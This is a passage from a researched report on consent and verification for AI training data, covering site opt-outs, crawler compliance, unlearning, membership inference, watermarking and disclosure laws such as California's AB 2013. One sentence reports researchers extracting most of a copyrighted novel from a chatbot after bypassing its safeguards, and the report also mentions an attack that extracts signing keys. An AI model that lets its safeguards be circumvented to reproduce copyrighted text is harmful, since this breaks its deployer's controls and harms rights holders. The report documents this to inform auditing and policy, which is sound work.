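Meta has not committed to the signal. The four companies that back it could still get opted-out text indirectly, because none has promised to avoid buying text from outside scrapers or taking it from Common Crawl. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, calls the signal "window dressing" for that reason, though he thinks it has some value (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

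### Who opts out

In 2024, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues published *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of 14,000 web domains used in three large training collections. They tracked changes to each site's robots.txt file and terms of service using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file fully blocked at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

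The restricted share of the text in these collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%. Many sites had blocked OpenAI, the best-known company, but not Meta. In the largest sources of one collection, C4, the restrictions covered 25.9% of the text for OpenAI but only 4.1% for Meta. It seems unlikely that so many owners were happy for Meta to train on text they refused to OpenAI.

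Websites' terms of service often conflicted with their robots.txt files. The terms restricted crawling for 45% of C4, but most crawlers don't read them. The audit does not treat the absence of a restriction as consent.

In October 2026, Lawenda examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, counting each site equally however much text it held. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Large, popular sites opt out far more often, and of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% had done so. The low overall shares therefore don't mean that restrictions have eased since 2024.

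Lawenda also asked who had set each signal. On the Czech list, 78% of opt-outs came from settings that a platform or hosting company had chosen for its customers.

| Service | Setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech shops | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
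| Squarespace | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet appears to have introduced its setting in a single release in August or September 2026. Within weeks, thousands of shops had opted out of AI training on their pages, and many of the owners may not know it. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". Similarly, a site may lack an opt-out because its platform never offered one. The maker of the work is often even further removed from the decision. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked robots.txt files for the sites behind a collection of images and captions. One was Pinterest's image server, where any signal comes from Pinterest and not from the photographer.

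Even measuring refusal is difficult. Lawenda's main lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. Measuring consent from the contents of a training collection will probably miss many of the people who refused.

### Whether crawlers obey

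The evidence on compliance with robots.txt is mixed. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports only moderate compliance among AI bots, with some violations due to bots using false names. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that blocked its declared one (*terms.txt*, 2026).

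Abu-Fadel cites more recent data on four companies' crawlers, which made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher sites in 30 days. Only 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt, but that is still 1.5 million, or roughly 1,000 per site per day. The low percentage doesn't show that the companies ignored the file, since a crawler can read it once and then fetch many pages.

Even when crawlers obey a site's instructions, the site can't always refuse training without also refusing other uses. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that collect pages for several purposes. If a small health site blocks such a bot to avoid training, patients may also stop finding the site.

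### Tests built with and without permission

The demand for tests has led to some of the best and worst consent practices in AI. In November 2025 Sony AI released FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which measures bias in software that analyses pictures of people. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and regions. Sony paid the participants, obtained their informed consent and let them withdraw. Participants reported their own ages, ancestry and pronouns, so researchers did not have to guess from the pictures. Some models were less accurate for people who used "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers linked this to greater variety in their hairstyles.

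Earlier face-recognition tests were very different. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, measured whether software could find a person among a million Flickr photographs of about 690,000 strangers. Photographers had licensed many of the pictures for reuse, but the people in them had usually not agreed to any use. The project later released 4.7 million more faces from Flickr as training data. Using people's photographs without asking them therefore spread from tests to training, as Vincent's third premise predicts that practices will.

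NIST, the US government's standards institute, has tested face recognition on images of visa applicants, people under arrest and exploited children. When researchers criticised this in 2019, NIST answered that other agencies had collected the images for their own work. Some of these tests may serve the public, for example by helping to identify victims. But a child in an abuse image can't consent, so testing on those images needs a justification other than consent.

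In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from past or current jobs so that OpenAI could compare its agents with human professionals. The request was for the actual documents, spreadsheets or code, not summaries. Contractors were told to remove confidential and personal information first. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that a company doing this was putting itself at great risk because it had to trust contractors to decide what was confidential. OpenAI declined to comment. Wired did not report how many files contractors uploaded.

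The contractor in such a project can agree or refuse, but her former employer and its customers cannot. If a hospital administrator uploads a staffing plan with the names removed, the plan still belongs to the hospital, and colleagues might recognise one another in it.

The different outcomes seem to depend on whose help the testers needed. Sony needed facts that only the people in the pictures could supply, so it had to deal with them. MegaFace needed only pictures. OpenAI needed contractors to hand over files, but it didn't need to speak to anyone else who had an interest in the files. Demand for tests is therefore most likely to improve consent when testers need the people concerned to take part, and they don't need that from people who wrote old web pages.

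Besides needing a good test, Sony was probably responding to years of criticism of scraped face collections and to the legal risks of using them. FHIBE is also tiny by the standards of training data. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion captioned images, more than 500,000 times as many. Sony got consent from 1,981 people, which shows that a company can get consent for a test but doesn't show that it could do so for a collection the size of LAION-5B.

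### Models trained on permitted data

Developers could instead train only on text that its owners have made available. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computing power. The Llama models were already old by then, and the best models of 2026 have had far more computing power and data of every kind, so the result can't show what those newer models would lose if trained only on such text.

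A less strict rule lets developers train on the web but excludes sites that have opted out. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained with and without those sites. Leaving the sites out barely affected general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. So a developer may be able to do without one physician's chapter, but a medical chatbot would probably perform worse without material from her publisher and its competitors.

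Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, shows that the rule works on a larger scale. Its developers trained a version with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They also applied newer opt-outs to pages crawled earlier, so site owners who objected late could still keep their old pages out of the training data. On multilingual tests, Apertus was competitive with other models whose developers publish their training data.

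Developers lose little text by respecting refusals, partly because so few people refuse. If they had to wait for every author to say yes, they would lose far more than the 1% to 4% of sites in Lawenda's figures. Open licences don't settle whether an author consented to training. A physician who posted a chapter under a Creative Commons licence in 2012 agreed to reuse in general, but probably didn't imagine a chatbot.

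### Changing one's mind after training

Withdrawing from a test can be simple. If one FHIBE participant leaves, Sony can delete about five images and researchers can recalculate the scores. But anyone who downloaded the old version would also have to delete the images, and nobody can be sure they all will.

A trained model is harder to fix because each document changes many of the same parameters, and later documents change them again. The reliable remedy is to train the model again without her chapter. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, it can go back to the last one made before the model saw the chapter and repeat the rest. With one chapter at a random point, that means repeating half the training on average. But if *k* authors withdraw, the developer has to go back to the earliest of their documents, and the average share it must repeat is

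*k*/(*k* + 1).

For nine authors that is 90%, so a developer with thousands of requests might as well start again.

Unlearning methods try to avoid this by adjusting the finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text. Longpre and colleagues considered these methods unreliable in 2024, and Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed one reason that year in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tested methods meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The models kept 21% of the material they should have lost, and 83% after compression, a routine step that stores each parameter less precisely. The adjustments were so small that rounding undid many of them.

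It is also unclear what the physician should expect a model to forget. Thousands of other pages report that magnesium sulfate lowers the risk of seizures, so a model trained without her chapter would give the same answer. She could reasonably want the model to stop reproducing her sentences or, as a separate request, want the company to stop profiting from her work.

Wührl and colleagues describe a modular design in which each data owner trains its own part of a model. This would make withdrawal easier, because the developer could switch off the publisher's part. But that would remove every other author's work along with the physician's, even if those authors wanted to stay.

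For ordinary models, the most practical contract would require the developer to delete the chapter and any rewritten versions from its stored collections by a certain date, and to leave the chapter out of every later training run. The leading companies replace their models often, so the physician might not have to wait long for a chatbot trained without her chapter. The old model could remain in use, though, and if the developer had published its parameters, nobody could recall the copies.

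## Verification: how a claim about training data can be checked

Suppose the physician's contract requires a developer to leave her chapter out of its next model. She can't tell from the new chatbot's advice whether the developer complied, because thousands of other pages contain the same facts. An auditor could examine evidence the developer kept while building the model, or a researcher could test the finished model for traces of the chapter. The evidence can cover all the training data, but only if the developer kept it and is honest. Testing the model needs much less cooperation, but it rarely gives a firm answer about a single document.

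### Vincent's signed records

Vincent proposes one format for attestations, which are signed statements by a named party that other people can check. It has separate record types for a contribution to training, an evaluation, a model's output and a later use of the model, such as in a health app. All four types share these fields:

- the subject (a dataset, model, answer or product) and the claim about it;
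- the contributor, who did the work, and the attester, who vouches for it;
- the evidence, such as a licence number or the hours worked;
- the verifier, who checked the claim;
- the date, the signatures and links to related records;
- which parts are public and which only auditors can see.

A hospital considering a health app could follow the links from the app to the model it uses, then to the physicians who tested that model and the publishers whose books were in its training data.

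To sign a record about the chapter, the publisher's software calculates the chapter's hash, a checksum of its exact text. It then signs the hash and the claim with a secret key. Anyone can use the publisher's public key to confirm that the publisher made this claim about this exact text, but not that the claim is true.

| Record | Who signs | What could be false | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
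| Training contribution | The publisher and the developer | The physician never agreed, or the developer listed her licensed chapter and left out pirated books | The physician, if she can see the record; an auditor with the training files |
| Evaluation | The testing organisation | Reviewers skimmed the answers or had a chatbot judge them | Someone who repeats a sample of the reviews |
| Output | The developer | A cheaper model wrote the answer | Few people outside the company |
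| Later use | The app's maker | The app has since switched to another model | The developer, from its billing records |

In one of Vincent's examples, a publisher signs a statement that a physician's cardiology chapter was in the data used to train a model. The publisher knows who wrote the chapter and what the licence allows, but it has no direct knowledge of the training, so the developer should sign that part. The publisher also profits from the licence, which makes it a poor witness to the author's consent. Vincent also gives a version in which the physician herself attests that she wrote the chapter and agreed to its use, which is much better evidence.

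The chain can also break without anyone lying. When the developer's software strips the tables from the chapter, the text no longer matches the hash the publisher signed. The link to the publisher is lost unless someone signs a record of the change.

### Tools for keeping the evidence

Vincent considers C2PA the closest existing technology. This standard, from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, attaches a signed history to a file. A camera can sign a photograph when taking it, and editing software can add an entry for each change. The standard also covers datasets and models. But Panchigar and colleagues point out that its designers meant it to establish where media came from, not to track what AI systems do with it. A crawler that saves only the text of a page will usually lose the history. The signatures can also be misleading. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates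 for its Z6III camera after a photographer got a Z6III to sign an image it had not taken.

Software companies use similar statements to protect their products from tampering. The system that builds a program signs a list of the source files and the hash of the result, so customers can tell whether anyone has replaced the program. This is common in open-source software, and some companies now sign AI models too. A signature on a model shows that the customer has the file the company released. The company could also include a list of training files with the signature, but no one could tell from the model whether the list was complete.

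A developer can at least make the list impossible to change later. Before training, it could hash every document, combine the hashes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remained, which it would publish. To prove later that the chapter was on the list, it would have to reveal only one hash from each round. For 25 billion documents that is

log₂(25 × 10⁹) ≈ 35 hashes,

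or about 1.1 kilobytes of data. The developer could still train on something that wasn't on the list.

Proofs of training address that problem. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one method in 2023 and tested it on small language models. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next interval of training and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. Suppose training has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly used pirated books in five. A verifier who repeats 50 randomly chosen intervals has about a 77% chance of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the verifier would have to repeat about 45% of the training. Checks that need less computation can point to suspicious intervals, but small additions of data are the hardest to catch.

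Repeating part of a model's training is realistic when its developer has published everything. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before its instruction tuning, replacing only some documents for an experiment. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI had released the data, its order and a saved copy of the model to start from.

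Commercial developers will not want to show a verifier that much. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it trained a model on a listed dataset without revealing the model or the dataset. But a system called Kaizen, published in 2024, needed at least 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The stage of OLMo's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 248 days, even if each step took no longer for OLMo, which is a hundred times larger than the classifier.

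Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors, including recent Nvidia AI chips, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program they ran. In principle, a developer could train a model this way and get a signature linking the model to its data. However, in October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from a server with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has to its own servers, so training in an independent data centre would be safer.

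### Looking for traces of one document

Membership inference tests check whether a model was trained on a particular text. They work because training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. A researcher gives the model the text and measures the probability it assigns to each word. High probabilities suggest that the model was trained on the text, but the text may also be easy to predict. A good test therefore compares these probabilities with those from a similar model that was not trained on the text.

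Banaei and colleagues had an almost ideal comparison. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the Allen Institute's original, which had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the text that the added documents replaced. Their main results use 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair added once.

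Banaei and colleagues compared matched pairs of documents, with only one document in each pair used for training. Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average, compared with its partner. The document used for training gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But a publisher with one chapter has no matched document to compare it with and no assurance that the developer used exactly one of the two. When Banaei and colleagues judged documents individually, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, they detected only 3.8% of the used ones.

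Even a much better test can be unconvincing if few of the documents were in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 documents, of which 5% were used for training, and the test detects 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- 500 × 0.30 = 150 correct flags
- 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 false flags
- 150 / (150 + 95) ≈ 61%

So a flagged document has about a 61% chance of having been used. With a prior probability *p*, a detection rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*, the chance is

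*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the 3.8% detection rate, the share of accusations that are correct falls to 17%. If other evidence, such as a download log, had already put the chance that the data was used at 50%, the hypothetical test would raise it to 97%. Membership inference is therefore more useful for adding to other evidence than for starting a case.

Some types of document are easier to detect than others. Using a separate threshold for each type, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The nurse's short forum answer about insulin would therefore probably be easier to detect than the physician's chapter. Documents are also easier to detect when the training data contains more copies of them. In a smaller experiment with scientific papers, the detection rate was 41% for papers that appeared four times and 79% for those that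 appeared eight times, so a widely pirated chapter might be detectable.

Researchers without a good comparison model are worse at detecting whether a text was used in training. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on used and unused texts matched for quality, date and vocabulary where possible. On average, the best methods ranked a used text above an unused one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion.

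### Testing a whole collection

A publisher can learn much more by combining evidence from many chapters. Suppose the difference between used and unused partners averages *d* standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting use, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a test needs roughly

*n* = (2.49/*d*)² pairs.

In the experiment, *d* was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs when they replaced the ideal comparison model with one trained on the same data in a different order. They needed 87 when they used the saved copy from before this stage of training, which anyone can download. A medical publisher could easily have 87 chapters.

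Finding comparable chapters that the developer had not used would be harder. Training on other scientific papers made unused papers more predictable by 0.042 on the study's scale, while being in the training data added only 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the papers had been in the training data, and testing more papers would only have made this error look more certain.

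### Whether a test can support an accusation

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can establish a sound false-positive rate for a membership test on a commercial model. A publisher testing for a book chapter, for example, would have to know what the same model would output if the developer had left that chapter out of the training data. Outsiders can't find this out because they don't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain the model.

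They reject the usual substitutes:

- Chapters published after training ended are certainly unused, but they may mention newer drugs or events, so the model might find them less predictable for that reason.
- Chapters from just before and just after the end of training are more alike. But developers may have collected some sources much earlier, and the official end date may be wrong.
- Unpublished drafts differ from the finished text. Publication also affects what other people write.

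The last problem would remain even if the drafts were perfect. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews and fan sites. Similarly, students may have quoted the published version of the physician's chapter widely online, so a model could favor that version without having trained on the chapter itself.

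Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that were not used in training but closely resemble items that were. A developer accused in court could run the auditor's test on such unused items and show the judge how often it was wrong.

One reply is to limit the share of accusations that are false. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do this with existing tests. Banaei and colleagues tried a standard procedure of this kind with a 5% limit. Even when half of the documents had been used in training, their original score identified none of them. A score that allowed for random variation within each document identified about 54 of 4,832. Their procedure also needed comparable documents known to be unused, so the main objection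 still applied.

The objection is convincing for closed models. For an open model, an outsider may be able to train a comparison model and measure the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues also accept some other kinds of test as sound.

### Marked text

A publisher can avoid the need for a second model by adding a random mark to its text before putting it online. Suppose it adds a random nine-digit number to the chapter's web page. Later it ranks that number and 999 other random numbers by the probability a model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the page, the real number is no more likely than the others to rank near the top, so its chance of being in the top *k* is at most *k*/1,000, or 1% for the top ten.

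The number must be random and give readers no reason to repeat it, whereas people quote the public canary strings in benchmarks. The developer's software may also remove the number when cleaning the data.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) puts the mark in the wording instead. An AI model rewrites a document several times, each time with a secret key that makes it favour certain words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. The published version should be no more predictable than the private ones to a model that has not trained on it.

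Researchers tested a detection method by adding marked versions of four benchmarks to the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. The method detected all four. If the model had not trained on them, the probability of results this strong would have ranged from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 150,000. Ordinary membership inference did no better than guessing. The method also found nothing in models that had not trained on the marked text.

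*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual formulas for watermark tests can give misleading probabilities, so it compared the real key with many random ones, much as in the nine-digit number example. Detection was perfect when a 1.7-billion-parameter model had seen enough marked text, but close to chance when it had seen little.

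To mark her text, the physician would have to let an AI model rewrite a medical chapter and then check every dose. The tests also need the probability that the model being tested assigns to each word, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Marking can't help with copies that crawlers took years ago.

### Getting the model to repeat a passage

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as evidence, in which someone gets a model to reproduce a long, unusual passage that wasn't in the prompt. As a rule of thumb, it should be at least two or three sentences long. The chance of a model producing the same 50 words in the same order by coincidence is negligible, so lawyers suing AI companies have relied on such evidence.

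In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported extracting 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly word for word, after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. A textbook chapter has far fewer copies online, so a model is much less likely to have memorised it. If a chatbot did repeat a page of the chapter, the physician would know that the developer had trained on some copy of those words, but not which copy.

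### A test for writing style

Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data work much better on fine-tuned models than on large pretrained ones, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuned models have had further training on a small, specialised dataset.

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a test that needs only a model's answers. Software gives the model neutral prompts, collects about 2,000 answers and compares their vocabulary and meaning with the data owner's dataset. If the similarity is high enough, the software reports that the model learned from data of that kind. The test worked even when the developer had paraphrased the data or passed its content on through another model. Averaged over a range of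 thresholds, it detected 95.62% of cases, with 4.38% false positives.

A positive result from this test would raise a 5% prior probability of use to only 53%. That is lower than the 61% in the invented example because false positives are more than four times as common. Huang and colleagues also used three datasets both to choose the thresholds and to measure the results. Some of the comparisons were easy. In one, the test had to distinguish Delaware court judgments from Arizona ones, and the state names were among the most distinctive words.

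The test also identifies a source rather than a document. In some trials, the owner's sample contained none of the records used in training, only others from the same website or court, and a positive result still counted as correct. A publisher might learn that someone had fine-tuned a model on its obstetrics books, but the physician who wrote a chapter wouldn't learn whether it was included. The results don't show whether the method would work on pretraining data, where one publisher's style is mixed with that of billions of other documents.

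### Gaming, certifiers and privacy

Vincent expects companies to be tempted to record whatever is easy to count. If buyers were impressed by the number of words physicians had written, a developer could add physicians' social media posts to its training data to raise the count. He hopes medical organisations will protect the meaning of such claims, as they already protect medical qualifications. Reporting shares instead of totals would also help. "We licensed 2,000 chapters" means little if the developer copied 200,000 others. An auditor can estimate the licensed share from a random sample.

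Signed records also give a lot of power to whoever checks them. Vincent accepts this and warns of cartels, certifiers that serve the companies they check, and costs that keep out small developers. The web has a similar problem because browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm who owns a website. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority called DigiNotar and issued a false certificate for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and Google later required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs for its Chrome browser to accept them. A log can't prevent a false certificate, but it lets the website's owner find it. A log of training records would let the physician search for her name and discover that a publisher had falsely claimed her consent.

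Strangers could search for her name too. Detailed records can also reveal a developer's data sources or a tester's secret questions, while vague ones are little better than advertising. Vincent proposes selective disclosure. For example, a medical board could issue a digital credential that proves the physician is a licensed obstetrician without revealing her name. The log could contain a hash instead of her name, but anyone could hash every name on the medical register and look for a match. To prevent this, the publisher would have to add a long random number to the name before hashing it and share that number only with her and the auditor.

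That protection would also let a dishonest publisher hide the entry from her by withholding the number. The log should therefore reject any claim of consent that the contributor hasn't signed with a key certified by the medical board. Somebody would still have to store a record linking her key to her identity, and the attack on Mercor shows that such records are vulnerable.

### Proving that a developer did not use something

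A single memorised page can prove that a developer used a book, but to prove that it didn't, the developer has to account for everything the model learned from. A negative test result is almost no help. If the physician's chapter had a 5% chance of being in the training data, a negative result from the test that detects 3.8% of used documents would lower that chance only to 4.9%, and one from the invented test with 30% detection would lower it only to 3.6%. The developer also controls the training data, and *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can alter that data can make membership tests wrong more often than right.

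Records are better evidence, but they have to be complete. If a developer sorts the hashes of its documents before combining them, it can prove that the chapter's hash isn't on the list by revealing the two neighbouring hashes it would fall between. This rules out only that exact text, because a copy with a different comma has a different hash. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that an unused text may overlap heavily with others in the training data. The developer would also have to show that the list covered the data from every stage of training, including purchased data, users' conversations and text from other models.

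A narrower claim is easier to check. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's earlier training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their new documents. They removed 156 documents and warned that shorter or paraphrased matches might remain. The physician's contract could require an auditor to run a similar search on the data from every stage of training. The auditor could then report that the files contained no passage of 40 words or more from her chapter, though the physician would still have to trust that the developer had handed over every file.

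## Demand: who has made companies disclose their data, and who might

Vincent's fourth premise is that somebody will want data records enough to insist on them or pay for them. Governments have gone furthest. Dozens of AI models now come with a public description of their training data because the law requires one, although most of the descriptions are vague. The most detailed list came out of a lawsuit. Buyers and insurers have asked for much less, though Vincent puts a good deal of hope in them.

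### California's twelve topics

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of the data they used to develop it. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether any of it is protected by copyright, and when the developer collected it and first used it.

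The law defines training to include testing and validation by the developer, so read literally, it also requires developers to describe the data behind their own tests. That comes close to Vincent's idea of one kind of record for both training and test data. But OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* doesn't mention test questions. It covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and notes that some of the data may be under copyright.

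Legislators had made this kind of answer easier. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, they changed the bill's wording from a "description of each dataset" to a "high-level summary". The firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets may still fall short of what the law requires.

Anthropic's summary is longer but not much more informative. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points out that the summary gives the size of the training data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of collection, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also ran the summary through an AI detector, which classified all of it as machine-written. He still thought it might be the best from any of the leading companies.

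These early summaries probably set the standard for other developers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote that many developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would publish. AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

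### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a form for this summary in July 2025, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". The form makes evasion easier to spot than California's open-ended topics do, because readers can compare each answer with its question. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long.

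| What the form asks for | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Whether it has bought licences from rights holders | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Private datasets from other third parties | Yes, in "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| The most relevant domain names crawled | Types of site, such as research repositories and government resources, but no names |
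| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

OpenAI's answer about domain names seems to fall well short of listing the top 10% of the domains it scraped, which the law firm Pinsent Masons explains developers are supposed to do. OpenAI also gives its crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. It was founded in 2015, so either someone else crawled the earliest pages or the date means something different, and OpenAI doesn't explain which in the summary.

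The physician whose chapter a crawler copied can look up the address of her publisher's page in Common Crawl's public index and see when the archive copied it. If she finds a copy from 2021, she knows that her chapter was in a collection that OpenAI drew on, but not whether it survived OpenAI's filters. She also won't find out whether OpenAI got the chapter through a private dataset or a deal with her publisher.

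Asking the companies directly hasn't worked much better. Researchers at two California universities used the state's privacy law to ask OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others about personal data in their training sets. None of the replies addressed that question, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

### What the threat of fines changed

The European duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Without a penalty, the duty achieved little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of their data, much as they had before the law applied. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12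 January.

The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model came out and three days before enforcement began. By 7 August there were 39 summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The count in the lab's running survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and another 46 models apparently lack a summary. Some of the missing summaries may not be late, because models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 (Maynard, 2026).

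Companies apparently filed summaries because of the fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but few have been specific so far. The lab complains of vague and incomplete summaries that are of limited use to rights holders, and Tech Policy Press reports that open-source developers do better than the large companies.

The Commission may press for more. By late August it had sent more than 30 AI companies questions about safety, security and how they train their models, according to Borak (2026). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. If the replies reveal something about training data, that would be a case of concern about safety helping data transparency. But the replies go to the Commission, and the physician has no right to read them.

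### xAI's appeal

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. It also argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

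California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product, like those on a food label, and that states have more freedom to require such facts than to compel other speech. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's argument that the information will help consumers choose between models. In March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

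xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country, including those about safety.

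One brief in the case connects testing and data as Vincent does. A group of AI researchers and two organisations told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that they listed benchmark contamination among the things secrecy can hide. The argument is sound, but AB 2013 is a poor remedy for contamination. Its twelve topics don't include overlap between training data and tests, so a developer could complete all twelve without checking for it.

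xAI's complaint about trade secrets is also hard to square with its conduct in Europe. It had filed a summary on the EU's form by late July, as Maynard describes. The form seems to have cost it little, since its broad size bands don't reveal how much data xAI used compared with its rivals.

### The case for lists of works

Creators want more detail than a summary gives. California's AB 412, introduced in February 2025 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required a developer to answer copyright owners who asked which of their works it had used. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), an owner who didn't get an answer could have sued for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. The Assembly passed an amended version that year, but the Senate postponed it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*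 (2025) reports that in December OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, told a legislative panel that the state shouldn't impose such a duty and that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders.

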